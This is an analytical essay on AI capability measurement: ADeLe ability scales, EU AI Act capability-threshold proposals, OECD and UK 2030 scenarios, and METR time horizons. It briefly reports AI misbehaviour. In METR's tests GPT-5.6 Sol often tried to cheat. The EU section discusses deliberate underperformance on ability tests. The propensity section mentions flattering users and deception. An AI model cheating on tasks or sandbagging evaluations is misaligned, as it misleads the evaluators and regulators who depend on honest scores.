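Level 5 is far harder to check. If one person in 10,000 can answer a question, a random sample of 1,000 has a 90% chance of including nobody who can. A sample of 100,000 would include about ten such people, but the true share could still plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 18 in 100,000. Testing specialists would require fewer participants. If half of all heart surgeons could answer a question and one adult in 50,000 were a heart surgeon, then at least one adult in 100,000 could answer it. The true share could be higher, because some people outside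 the profession might also know the answer.

Guessing adds another problem. One person in ten will correctly guess the answer to a multiple-choice question with ten options, so raw success rates would never place the question above level 2, however hard it was. Researchers would have to correct for guessing or ask the question without the options.

Levels above 5 are extrapolated, because the best models still answer many level 5 questions correctly and their success rates have not yet fallen to 50%. Suppose a model's success falls only from 90% at level 1 to 78% at level 5. A logistic curve through those two points reaches 50% at about level 10, well beyond the hardest questions in the set. To limit such extrapolation, Zhou and colleagues assume that every model's success falls to zero by level 20, and give this assumption half the total weight when fitting the curve. An ability of 7 therefore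 reflects the assumed shape of the curve as well as the model's answers. It also has no tested link to people, and from about level 11 no link is possible, because the rule of thumb would require more people than are alive.

### Whether it is a ratio scale

Zhou and colleagues describe their scales as ratio scales, which in Stevens's scheme have equal steps and a true zero. They want a level 6 question to demand twice as much as a level 3 question. Their case for a true zero is reasonable, since a question can require no quantitative reasoning at all. Their case for equal steps is weaker. They point out that researchers often treat ratings with five or more levels as if the steps were equal, but this convention isn't evidence that the steps on these scales are equal.

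The claim that level 6 is twice level 3 conflicts with how ADeLe ties levels to people. If a tenth as many people can answer questions at each level as at the one below, then a thousandth as many can answer a level 6 question as a level 3 question. The levels would work like earthquake magnitudes, where each step multiplies the quantity and zero is a convention. The two versions of the rule, one in 10^l people and one in 10^(l−1), put zero in different places. Switching from the second to the first turns levels 3 and 6 into levels 2 and 5 for the same two questions, which changes the ratio between them from 2 to 2.5.

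The logistic curve doesn't support ratio comparisons between levels either. Zhou and colleagues say that doubling the demand can be understood as halving the log odds of success (the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). But on a logistic curve, each extra level subtracts the same amount from the log odds. For the invented model above, the log odds are 1.4 at level 2 and −0.6 at level 4, whereas halving would give 0.7.

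The evidence so far supports an ordinal scale on most dimensions, since harder levels produce more failures. Calibrating the scales on people could plausibly make the steps equal. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* proposes doing this by setting the units of a scale from human data. Until someone does, level 4 in logic and level 4 in social understanding may not be equally rare among people.

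### Extensions

Zhou and colleagues designed the scales to be extended. They suggest a second set of rubrics for questions rated 5+, which would sort them into levels from 5 to 10+ without changing any lower ratings. They have also produced a smaller set of 6,179 questions that costs less to run and gives similar ability profiles. Researchers can contribute through *ADeLe v1.0*, a public platform from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Images, robotics and agents that act over many steps still need rubrics of their own.

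The method's furthest extension so far is from abilities to propensities, which are a system's tendencies, such as taking risks or flattering users. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a forum post by one of the method's co-authors, singles out this extension as potentially useful for safety testing. An ability profile would not reveal a tendency to take reckless risks, which can lead a capable system to do harm.

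Propensities need a different curve, because more is not always better. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the example of a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option is worth most on average ($15). A system that is too cautious takes the $10, and a reckless one gambles on the $500. Each question therefore has an ideal band of propensity, with a lower limit l and an upper limit u, and the probability of success is

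P = A / [(1 + e^(a(l − θ))) × (1 + e^(a(θ − u)))]

where θ is the system's propensity, a sets how steeply success falls at the edges and A makes P equal 100% in the middle of the band. In the example, the band for risk aversion runs from −3 to 1. With the basic slope set to 1, the formula gives a success rate of 100% at −1, 54% at 1 and only 4% at 3. If there is no upper limit, the formula becomes the ordinary ability curve.

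Romero-Alvarado and colleagues wrote rubrics running from −3 to +3 for four tendencies: preferring red or blue, avoiding risk, seeking company, and giving answers without knowing enough. GPT-4.1 used the rubrics to estimate each question's band. The researchers then pushed models from six families towards one extreme or the other and measured how far they moved. Propensities estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on other tasks, and propensities and abilities together predicted it better than either alone.

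The researchers made the questions easy so that wrong answers would reflect a tendency and not a lack of ability. In most real tasks, either could cause a failure, and a model's natural tendencies may be weaker than the ones the researchers induced. A preference for red over blue is also much easier to define than a tendency to deceive, where people may disagree about the ideal band.

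## A proposal to use ability levels in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act defines its categories of AI model by capability, but in practice regulators sort models mainly by how much computation their training took. Burden and colleagues propose a way to use ADeLe's ability levels to decide whether a model belongs in one of those categories. Their study is one of six by outside experts published in October 2025 by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, to inform the Act's implementation. None of the six is Commission policy.

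### Two categories and two amounts of compute

The EU AI Act's first category is the general-purpose AI model, which shows "significant generality" and is capable of "competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks". Its provider must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A second category is the general-purpose model with systemic risk, whose provider must also evaluate the model, report serious incidents and secure it against attack. Article 51 puts a model in this category if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models".

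A model's own capabilities alone determine whether it is general-purpose, but whether it has high-impact capabilities also depends on how it compares with other models, so it could lose that status without changing. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) confirm that the Commission has no fixed level of capability in mind.

For now, both definitions rely on training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Act gives no figure for the first category, so the guidelines use more than 10²³ FLOP, together with the ability to generate language, or images or video from text. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the drafts, shows that the Commission first proposed 10²² FLOP. The Commission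 raised the figure after deciding that some of its small example models, which came from academic and non-profit groups, were unrepresentative.

A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. By this formula, a model with one billion parameters reaches 10²³ FLOP after training on about 17 trillion tokens, and a model with 100 billion parameters reaches 10²⁵ FLOP on the same data.

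The Commission calls compute "an imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, and it allows exceptions. A model that only transcribes speech isn't general-purpose, even if its training took 10²⁴ FLOP, and a model trained with less than 10²³ FLOP can qualify if it is unusually versatile. The guidelines contain no test of versatility, but Burden and colleagues propose one.

### From 14 abilities to four domains

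Burden and colleagues start from the list of 14 abilities that ADeLe also draws on and keep four domains:

- attention and search
- comprehension and expression
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction
- quantitative and logical reasoning

The proposal drops vision, hearing, navigation, memory, planning, social understanding and several other abilities. The reasons given are that a model can be general-purpose without mastering everything and that a short list is less work for testers. The proposal concedes that other selections would be defensible. Planning seems the most questionable omission, since much of what people now ask AI agents to do requires it.

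The assessor first decides what to test, including any tools, and excludes models that cannot take instructions for varied tasks. The remaining models take tests in each of the four domains, in whichever medium they handle best, and receive an ADeLe level for each domain (the level of demand at which they succeed half the time). The assessor then either averages the levels and compares the result with a threshold, or counts how many domains reach the threshold. Burden and colleagues leave the choice of rule and threshold to the regulator.

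The Commission's criterion also covers image and video generators, which would need their own tests because ADeLe's rubrics are for text.

### Which models pass at 4.0

Burden and colleagues tried the method on the 15 models that Zhou and colleagues had tested. The table shows the eight that averaged above 3. The R1 models are distilled, which means their makers trained them on answers from a larger model, DeepSeek-R1.

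| Model | Arithmetic mean | Harmonic mean | Passes at 3.5 | Passes at 3.75 | Passes at 4.0 | Passes at 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 | 5.19 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI o1-mini | 4.44 | 4.40 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| R1 distilled, 32 billion parameters | 4.40 | 4.34 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| R1 distilled, 14 billion | 4.13 | 4.09 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | 3.84 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
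| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 3.73 | 3.70 | Yes | No | No | No |
| R1 distilled, 7 billion | 3.68 | 3.64 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Llama 3.2, 90 billion | 3.63 | 3.58 | Yes | No | No | No |

At a threshold of 4.0, a distilled model with 14 billion parameters is general-purpose, but Llama 3.1 405B, which is 29 times its size, is not. That could be fair, since the smaller model reasons step by step before answering and reasoning helps in the four domains. But the legal result is odd. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15 trillion tokens, which works out at roughly 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well above the level at which the Act presumes high-impact capabilities. Because Article 51 applies only to general-purpose models, Llama 3.1 405B would be subject to neither set of duties.

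Burden and colleagues favour an intermediate threshold of 4.0. They say it seems to mark the point at which users or experts would intuitively call a model general-purpose, and they give GPT-4o as the example. However, GPT-4o scores below 4.0 on all three means they calculated (3.90, 3.87 and 3.84), so this threshold would exclude it. The next threshold they tried, 3.75, would include GPT-4o but exclude Llama 3.1 405B by 0.02.

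A threshold of 4.0 would make the category of general-purpose models far narrower than the Act's preamble describes. Under Recital 98, models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision, should count as general-purpose. Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest Llama model in the study, fits that description but scores only 1.61. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from the family of models behind the original ChatGPT, also falls below the threshold, at 2.30.

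A level of 4.0 is also hard to relate to the Act's word "competently". Under the calibration that Burden and colleagues suggest, only about one person in 10,000 could solve a level 4 task, so level 4 requires much more than competence usually does. Until someone tests that calibration on people, the number only measures how a model compares with other models.

The choice of threshold affects which models pass far more than the choice of average. Raising the threshold from 3.5 to 4.5 cuts the number of models that pass from eight to one. Burden and colleagues tried 17 thresholds, from 1 to 5 in steps of 0.25. Based on the scores in their table, switching between the arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means changes no model's result at any of these thresholds. They suggest the arithmetic mean because it is the simplest.

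The means agree because these models have fairly even profiles. With a threshold of 4.0, a model with levels of 6, 6, 6 and 1 would pass on its arithmetic mean (4.75) and fail on its harmonic mean (2.67). A test of generality should handle such a model, but the 15 models give no evidence about which mean would do so best.

### Three domains out of four

Burden and colleagues also suggest requiring a model to reach the threshold in at least three of the four domains. They worry that requiring all four would disqualify good models for a weakness in just one.

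Suppose the threshold is 4.0 and a model has levels of 4.3, 4.2, 4.1 and 3.2. It passes the three-of-four rule, but its average of 3.95 is below the threshold. A second model, with levels of 5.5, 4.5, 3.6 and 3.6, passes on its average of 4.3 but fails the three-of-four rule because it reaches the threshold in only two domains. The three-of-four rule ignores how low the weakest level is, so a model with no reasoning ability could still pass, although few people would expect it to perform a wide range of tasks competently.

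The study does not show how this rule would apply to the 15 models. Its chart counts six abilities instead of four domains, because it splits language into comprehension and expression, and reasoning into logical and quantitative. A model that is weak at both kinds of reasoning therefore fails one domain out of four but two abilities out of six. Burden and colleagues do report that, for many current models, a small change in the number of required passes changes the result. A regulator would have to decide whether to count domains or abilities before setting that number.

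### One measure from many benchmarks

*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), another of the six studies, uses benchmark scores instead of abilities defined in advance. It applies principal component analysis to many models' scores to find the weighted sum that best separates the models. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so a single sum can capture most of the differences. In the paper's example, with 33 models and four benchmarks, it captured 69% of the variation.

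The benchmarks were MMLU-Pro (exam questions in many subjects), GPQA-diamond (very hard science questions), the top level of MATH (competition problems) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). With each result as a fraction between 0 and 1, the formula is

score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA-diamond + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

GPT-4o's results of 0.735, 0.439, 0.476 and 0.902 give it a score of 0.98, or 0.99 with unrounded weights. Hobbhahn and colleagues use GPT-4o's score as an illustrative threshold. Nine of the 33 models reach it, but Llama 3.1 405B, which scores 0.52, does not.

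Setting the threshold by a reference model suits the Act's relative definition of high-impact capabilities, but the reference has to be updated as models improve. The study's data are from February 2025, and according to the study, o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would have been a more realistic reference by July. With o1-preview as the reference, only two of the 33 models would have qualified.

After standardisation, the four benchmarks have almost equal weight (between 23% and 26% each), so a plain average would rank the models in much the same way. Hobbhahn and colleagues offer a version close to a plain average for regulators who want something easier to explain.

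Some of the researchers behind ADeLe object both to this kind of analysis and to factor analysis. The *ADELE technical blog* calls it inconsistent to say that language models have only one to three underlying capabilities and also that their abilities are jagged. The objection is stronger for the first legal category than for the second, because a single measure of overall strength cannot show whether a model's abilities are broad, though it can rank models near the frontier without explaining their differences.

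The example also shows how easily a test can go wrong. DeepSeek-R1 came third from last because it kept running out of tokens before answering. The table lists Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, at 73.3% on the hardest MATH problems, slightly ahead of o1-preview, and at 8.3% on MMLU-Pro, worse than guessing among ten options. Hobbhahn and colleagues describe the table as a proof of concept with many known failures, and say they estimated a few missing entries.

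They also tested whether the ranking was stable. Dropping any one benchmark left about 96% of model pairs in the same order. That is good for a ranking, but small changes in score can still move models near a legal threshold across it. Mistral Large scored 0.94, just below GPT-4o, and four more correct answers on GPQA-diamond's 198 questions would have put it above the threshold.

### Ability or compute as the legal trigger

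Compute has the advantage of being known early, because a company plans it before training starts. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ FLOP. Nobody can measure a model's ability level until the model exists. Developers can forecast benchmark results from smaller models, but a forecast that is wrong by a tenth of a level could put the model in the wrong category. According to *Recital 111* of the EU AI Act, people may understand a model's full capabilities better only after its release. Early notice is less important for the first category, where the main duties are documentation and transparency, so ability levels are more practical there.

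Compute is also cheaper to check. An ability test requires running thousands of questions, and calibrating it on people would add a one-off cost. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest treating a benchmark as too burdensome if it costs more than $1,000 or takes one skilled person more than three days. They would also test in stages, so that a model scoring below 65% on MMLU-Pro needs no further tests. This saves money, but an error in the first stage could end an assessment too early, as DeepSeek-R1's faulty score of 49.9% would have done.

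Any sharp threshold gives companies a reason to keep a model just below it, and the rule determines how much ability they must give up to do so. If the rule uses the average across four domains and a model averages 4.05 against a threshold of 4.0, lowering its score in one domain by slightly more than 0.2 is enough. If the rule covers only models that reach 4.0 in all four domains, lowering any one score below 4.0 is enough. If it covers models that reach 4.0 in at least three, a model that does so in all four must be weakened in two. The three-of-four rule is therefore harder to game than the all-four rule, even though the all-four rule looks stricter.

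Compute thresholds also have loopholes. The guidelines accept estimates with an error margin of 30%, so a company could report 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith when the true figure was 1.1 × 10²⁵. They also don't count the compute used to train the larger model from which a smaller one is distilled. The smaller model can therefore gain abilities that its compute figure doesn't reflect but that an ability test would detect.

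Deliberate underperformance is a problem only for ability tests. A provider that wants to avoid regulation has a reason to make its model score badly, or to run the test in a way that doesn't bring out the model's best work. Hobbhahn and colleagues would ban training on the test questions, prescribe the test conditions in detail and use the regulator's result if it is much better than the company's. They also expect companies to avoid low scores to protect their reputations. This safeguard looks weak, because a company could advertise what its full product achieves and submit a lower score from the bare model. The regulator would need to run its own tests, which it has had the power to do since 2 August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

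Both kinds of threshold become outdated. As training methods improve, developers need less compute to reach the same ability, so a fixed amount of compute becomes a worse guide to ability. The example from Hobbhahn and colleagues already contains mismatches in both directions. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B was trained on about 18 trillion tokens using roughly 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the Act's threshold, but it scored 1.11. Llama 3.1 405B used more than four times as much compute and scored half as high.

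A threshold set at a fixed ability level should stay useful for longer, since a level 4 task stays equally demanding. Burden and colleagues still recommend recalibrating the threshold periodically based on new models' performance. If regulators raised it each time models improved, "general-purpose" would become a relative category too, although its definition does not call for this. Hobbhahn and colleagues want their benchmarks and threshold updated every six months, which fits the relative category but leaves companies unsure which rules will apply to their next model. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, similarly objects that benchmarks saturate and change too quickly to provide legal certainty on their own, and it asks for a capability-based route as an option alongside compute.

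That combination seems the best use of ability levels at present. Compute can be used to identify early, and with little effort, which models need attention, and ability tests can be used to correct the errors. The Act already allows for such corrections. A provider whose model passes 10²⁵ FLOP may submit actual or forecast benchmark results to show that the model is not among the most advanced. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, using the criteria in the EU AI Act's *Annex XIII*, which include the model's size, training data, and types of input and output. The European Commission's help desk for the Act says that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive.

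### What the Commission had done by late 2026

By early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have adopted a capability threshold for either category or run an official trial of either proposal. In a footnote to its 2025 guidelines, the Commission says only that it may consider benchmarks in future when deciding whether a model is general-purpose. For systemic risk, however, Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the thresholds and add benchmarks when necessary to reflect the state of the art.

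In February, Bertuzzi reported in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (2026) that, according to an internal document, the Commission had moved the criteria for designating systemic-risk models down its list of priorities. LexisNexis reported in *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) that a review of the compute threshold was among the year's priorities, and that it was unclear whether the demoted items would have to wait beyond 2026. In April, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that tens of models would probably pass the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so.

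Technical standards have not filled the gap. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, says that the Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models.

Enforcement began in the meantime. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. A provider that wants to contest its classification can already send the Commission benchmark results, but the guidelines don't specify which benchmarks count or how low a score must be.

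## Levels and other yardsticks in forecasts of AI progress

The EU's two categories apply to models that companies have built or are about to train. Governments also have to prepare for AI that nobody has built yet, and they can use capability levels to describe it. In February 2026 Hobbs and colleagues used the OECD's nine scales to describe four scenarios for 2030. They drew on interviews with nine experts, comments from an OECD expert group, past trends and published research.

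### Four scenarios on nine scales

In "Progress Stalls", the best AI of 2030 closely resembles that of 2025. Hobbs and colleagues compare this to passenger aircraft, whose speed rose from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. AI does short, clearly defined tasks, and people must supply the context and check the results. In "Progress Slows", advances slow because developers have already made the easy ones, as happened with antibiotics after the 1960s. AI is a useful assistant for digital tasks that would take a person hours or days.

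In "Progress Continues", AI progress resembles Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing power on a chip. People set goals and limits, and AI completes many digital projects that would take a professional about a month. In "Progress Accelerates", the pace increases, as it did when DNA sequencing became cheaper. AI matches or surpasses people in most or all cognitive abilities, while robots still lag in most roles.

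| Scale | Late 2024 | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Manipulation | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
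| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

In "Progress Stalls", AI levels off after 2025, but the scenario's scores are the same as the ratings of late 2024. This implies that a year of new models did not raise any rating. In "Progress Slows", five scales keep their old scores because AI improves on them by less than a full level.

Hobbs and colleagues do not assign probabilities to the scenarios. They say the evidence cannot rule any of them out and that the experts had little confidence in their own predictions. The experts expected performance that fits "Progress Slows" or "Progress Continues". Some also thought superintelligence by 2030 was plausible, while others doubted that AI would match people even within decades.

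This caution makes the scenarios hard to use for budgeting. A government might spend very differently on a scenario with a 2% chance than on one with a 40% chance, and both could be called plausible. Nobody can score the scenarios afterwards either, since they cover everything from a plateau to superintelligence. They are more useful for testing plans. A plan that works in all four scenarios can be adopted without knowing which is most likely, but few plans are that robust.

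### Variants, and what lies above level 5

The four scenarios assume that abilities keep improving at roughly their current relative rates. Eight variants relax this assumption. In "Forgetful AI", progress continues except in memory and learning, so knowledge stays at level 3 instead of reaching 4. Social interaction and problem solving also end up one level lower than in the main scenario, because AI needs to remember people to deal with them naturally and needs context to solve harder problems. The nine scores capture this variant well.

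The scores are less informative for "AI as a Narrow Tool", a variant of "Progress Stalls". Here AI gets better at solving problems in fields such as coding and mathematics, but the gains don't carry over to other work. Only the problem-solving score changes, rising from 2 to 3. A system that had improved at every kind of problem could also get a 3, so the score doesn't show that the gains are narrow.

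Superintelligence presents a different difficulty, because the OECD's scales end at human level. Hobbs and colleagues give AGI a 5 on all nine scales. For superintelligence, they write ">5" on the seven cognitive scales and leave manipulation and robotic intelligence at 5. They don't describe ">5", so it covers everything from a system that does human intellectual work somewhat faster or more accurately to one that can do intellectual work no person can do. It also can't show whether a system already above 5 is still improving.

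The OECD could add levels above 5, but it would have to describe performance that nobody has seen. DeepMind's grid would not help, because its top level also covers all performance better than the best human's. Forecasters who want a measure without a fixed top have mostly turned to the length of tasks that AI can complete.

### Task length as a yardstick

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task an AI agent can handle. Task length is the time a human expert needs, and the AI is usually several times faster. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which an agent would succeed half the time. This definition applies Thurstone's rule again, with human working time as the measure of difficulty.

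Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a computer can score them. METR hires skilled professionals to attempt them and averages the times of those who succeed. The AI agent gets six attempts at each task. METR then fits a logistic curve to the results, which in its usual form is

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the human time, h the horizon and k the steepness of the curve. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 137 minutes and its 80% horizon was 26 minutes, which implies a k of about 0.83. On that curve, GPT-5 would succeed at 23% of ten-hour tasks, and it would reach 99% only on tasks that take a person about half a minute. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because they would require many more very short tasks and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

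A 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and a model can be much more reliable on some than on others. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon also doesn't cover everything a professional does in two hours, because the people METR hires start without background knowledge of the project, as a new employee would. Someone who knew the code might finish much sooner.

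### Reworking the OECD's extrapolation

Hobbs and colleagues extend these trends to mid-2030 as one of several inputs to their scenarios. For software, they start from GPT-5's 137 minutes and a doubling time of seven months. (One sentence in their annex gives 217 minutes, apparently a slip for 2 hours 17 minutes.) Eight doublings take 56 months, which is roughly the time from late 2025 to mid-2030:

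137 minutes × 2⁸ = 35,072 minutes ≈ 585 hours ≈ 24 days

If the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes r times as long as the one before, n doublings take 7 × (rⁿ − 1) / (r − 1) months. With an r of 1.3, only about 4.7 doublings fit into 56 months, which gives a horizon of 58 hours.

| Scenario | Assumption about doubling | Published software horizon, mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Stalls | One more doubling, then none | 4 hours |
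| Slows | Each takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days |
| Continues | Every 7 months | 24 days |
| Accelerates | Each takes 10% less time than the last | Over 1 month |

The projected horizon of 585 hours is about 24 days of 24 hours each. At eight hours a day, it is 73 working days, or about three and a half months of full-time work.

The published horizon for "Progress Continues" is 12 times as long as the one for "Progress Slows" (about ten times before rounding). The two scenarios differ by one level on seven of the OECD's scales and not at all on language or social interaction. The horizons for "Progress Stalls" and "Progress Slows" also differ 12-fold, but the levels differ on only four scales. The comparison shows how much change can take place within one level, though it does not give a conversion rate, because Hobbs and colleagues did not calculate the levels from the horizons.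 A company deciding whether to give AI a two-day job or a three-month project would learn little from a problem-solving score that rises from 3 to 4.

The calculation for "Progress Accelerates" is the most fragile. Taken literally, it allows about 15 doublings by mid-2030 and gives a horizon of roughly ten years of continuous work. Because each doubling is 10% shorter than the last, infinitely many would fit into 70 months, and the horizon would become infinite in late 2031. Hobbs and colleagues stop at a horizon of one month because they think the measure breaks down beyond that, and they call the 10% figure "relatively arbitrary". They estimate that the scenario would arrive in 2027 if each doubling were 30% shorter than the last, in 2034 if it were 3% shorter and in 2037 without any acceleration.

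Other kinds of task have very different trends. The distance a Tesla can drive without human intervention, expressed as driving time, doubles only every 20 months and reaches just one day even in the "Progress Accelerates" scenario. The horizon for operating a computer by sight starts at under two minutes but doubles every four months, so it passes a month in "Progress Continues".

### How well METR can measure long horizons

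METR's measurements in 2026 rose quickly and became much less precise.

| Model | Published | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4.8 hours | 1.8 to 20 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as failure | June 2026 | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating attempts discarded | June 2026 | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |

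The two rows for GPT-5.6 Sol come from the same test, scored in two ways. The model often tried to cheat, and METR's (2026) standard method counts those attempts as failures. Counting them as successes would have put the horizon above 270 hours, far outside the range that the tasks can measure reliably. The choice of scoring rule changed the result by a factor of more than 20, about twice the gap between two of the OECD's scenarios.

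Even after METR (2026) expanded its set to 228 tasks in January, only 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR (2026) reported in a March note on sources of error that none took longer than 30 hours. When a model succeeds at most of the long tasks, the curve has to extend past the data, and a few results can shift it considerably. In May METR began warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Adding longer tasks is expensive because someone has to do them. At $100 an hour, one human attempt at a 585-hour task would cost $58,500.

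The human times are uncertain too. METR treats them as exact, although some tasks have few successful attempts and others have only an estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that an error as large as the typical difference between people could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every human time were twice what METR recorded, every horizon would double and the rate of growth would stay the same. The rate would be wrong only if the error grew with task length, for instance because METR had hired stronger people for the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data.

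Minutes form a ratio scale, but difficulty for AI need not rise in proportion to task length, so a doubling of task length doesn't amount to a doubling of ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly increased between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Progressing from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more broadly that no measure of AI has steps of equal size, so nobody can establish whether AI ability is growing exponentially or levelling off. That is right about ability in the abstract, but a forecast of which software tasks AI will complete doesn't need equal steps, as long as it is limited to software tasks.

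### The scenarios beside the evidence of late 2026

AI progress on software tasks overtook the slower OECD scenarios almost at once. METR published its estimate for Opus 4.6 in the same month as the scenarios, and even the lower end of the estimate's interval, 5.3 hours, was above the four hours that "Progress Stalls" allows for 2030.

In November, METR released a new version of its chart in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), using a new task set that includes much longer and more open-ended work. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon has been doubling every 3.6 months.

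If a working week is 40 hours, the software horizon is already close to the two days (48 hours) projected for mid-2030 in "Progress Slows". The OECD's curves for "Progress Continues" and "Progress Accelerates" both imply only about eight hours by November 2026. If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach the 585 hours of "Progress Continues" in early 2028. The comparison is rough because the task set changed and the 40-hour figure is second-hand, but these problems alone can't easily explain a fivefold difference between 40 hours and eight.

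Evidence from less structured work points the other way. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on actual tasks from Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

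In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam (2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data from OpenAI and Google about work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios reflect both errors in the extrapolation and the difference between tidy test tasks and messy real ones, so they don't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly. But METR also reports that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when someone judges the whole result instead of running an automatic check. Naam's finding that the extrapolated horizons are too long for real work is therefore credible, even if the size of the gap is not.

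The choice of tasks can thus matter more than the choice between "Progress Slows" and "Progress Continues". Hobbs and colleagues anticipated this pattern, expecting the fastest progress where developers can train models on answers that are easy to verify. Late 2026 looks most like a much stronger version of their "Narrow Tool" variant, in which coding improves far faster than judgement. But it is too early to pick that variant, because a few tests of judgement cannot replace new ratings on all nine scales.

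### The UK government's five scenarios

The UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science) published its own scenarios for 2030 in June 2026. *AI 2030 Scenarios* describes five: Slow Burn, Open Frontier, Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. The web version, *AI Scenarios 2030*, groups them by whether progress in AI capabilities has slowed, continued or taken off by 2030. Unlike the OECD, GO-Science has no separate trajectory for a stall.

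The five scenarios use only three trajectories, so some share a trajectory and differ in other ways. GO-Science also considers whether AI remains controllable, how widely people adopt it, whether it replaces workers or complements them, and whether countries cooperate. The full document emphasizes these other factors, with a 13-page annex on critical uncertainties and a two-page annex on capability trajectories. This approach suits an employment ministry better than nine capability scores do, because equally capable AI could lead to mass redundancies in one country and higher wages in another.

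The three trajectories are harder to use as a record of what happened. GO-Science defines them relative to current trends, so an observer first has to choose a trend. Someone who followed METR's software tasks in late 2026 would say that progress had continued or taken off. But according to Naam, OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied, so someone who followed that measure could reasonably say that progress had slowed.

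### OpenAI's five stages

Companies and forecasters often describe progress by events instead of levels, predicting when AI will be able to do a certain thing. Such a forecast is useful only if people who disagree about AI can later agree on whether the event happened.

In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had shown its employees a scale with five stages:

1. Chatbots, which converse in ordinary language
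2. Reasoners, which solve basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate who has no tools
3. Agents, which can spend several days acting on a user's behalf
4. Innovators, which help to invent things
5. Organizations, which can do the work of a whole organisation

OpenAI placed itself at stage 1 and close to stage 2. The stages have memorable names, but they mix different kinds of progress. The second is defined by ability, the third by how long a system acts on its own (which DeepMind grades on a separate scale), and the fifth by the size of the job.

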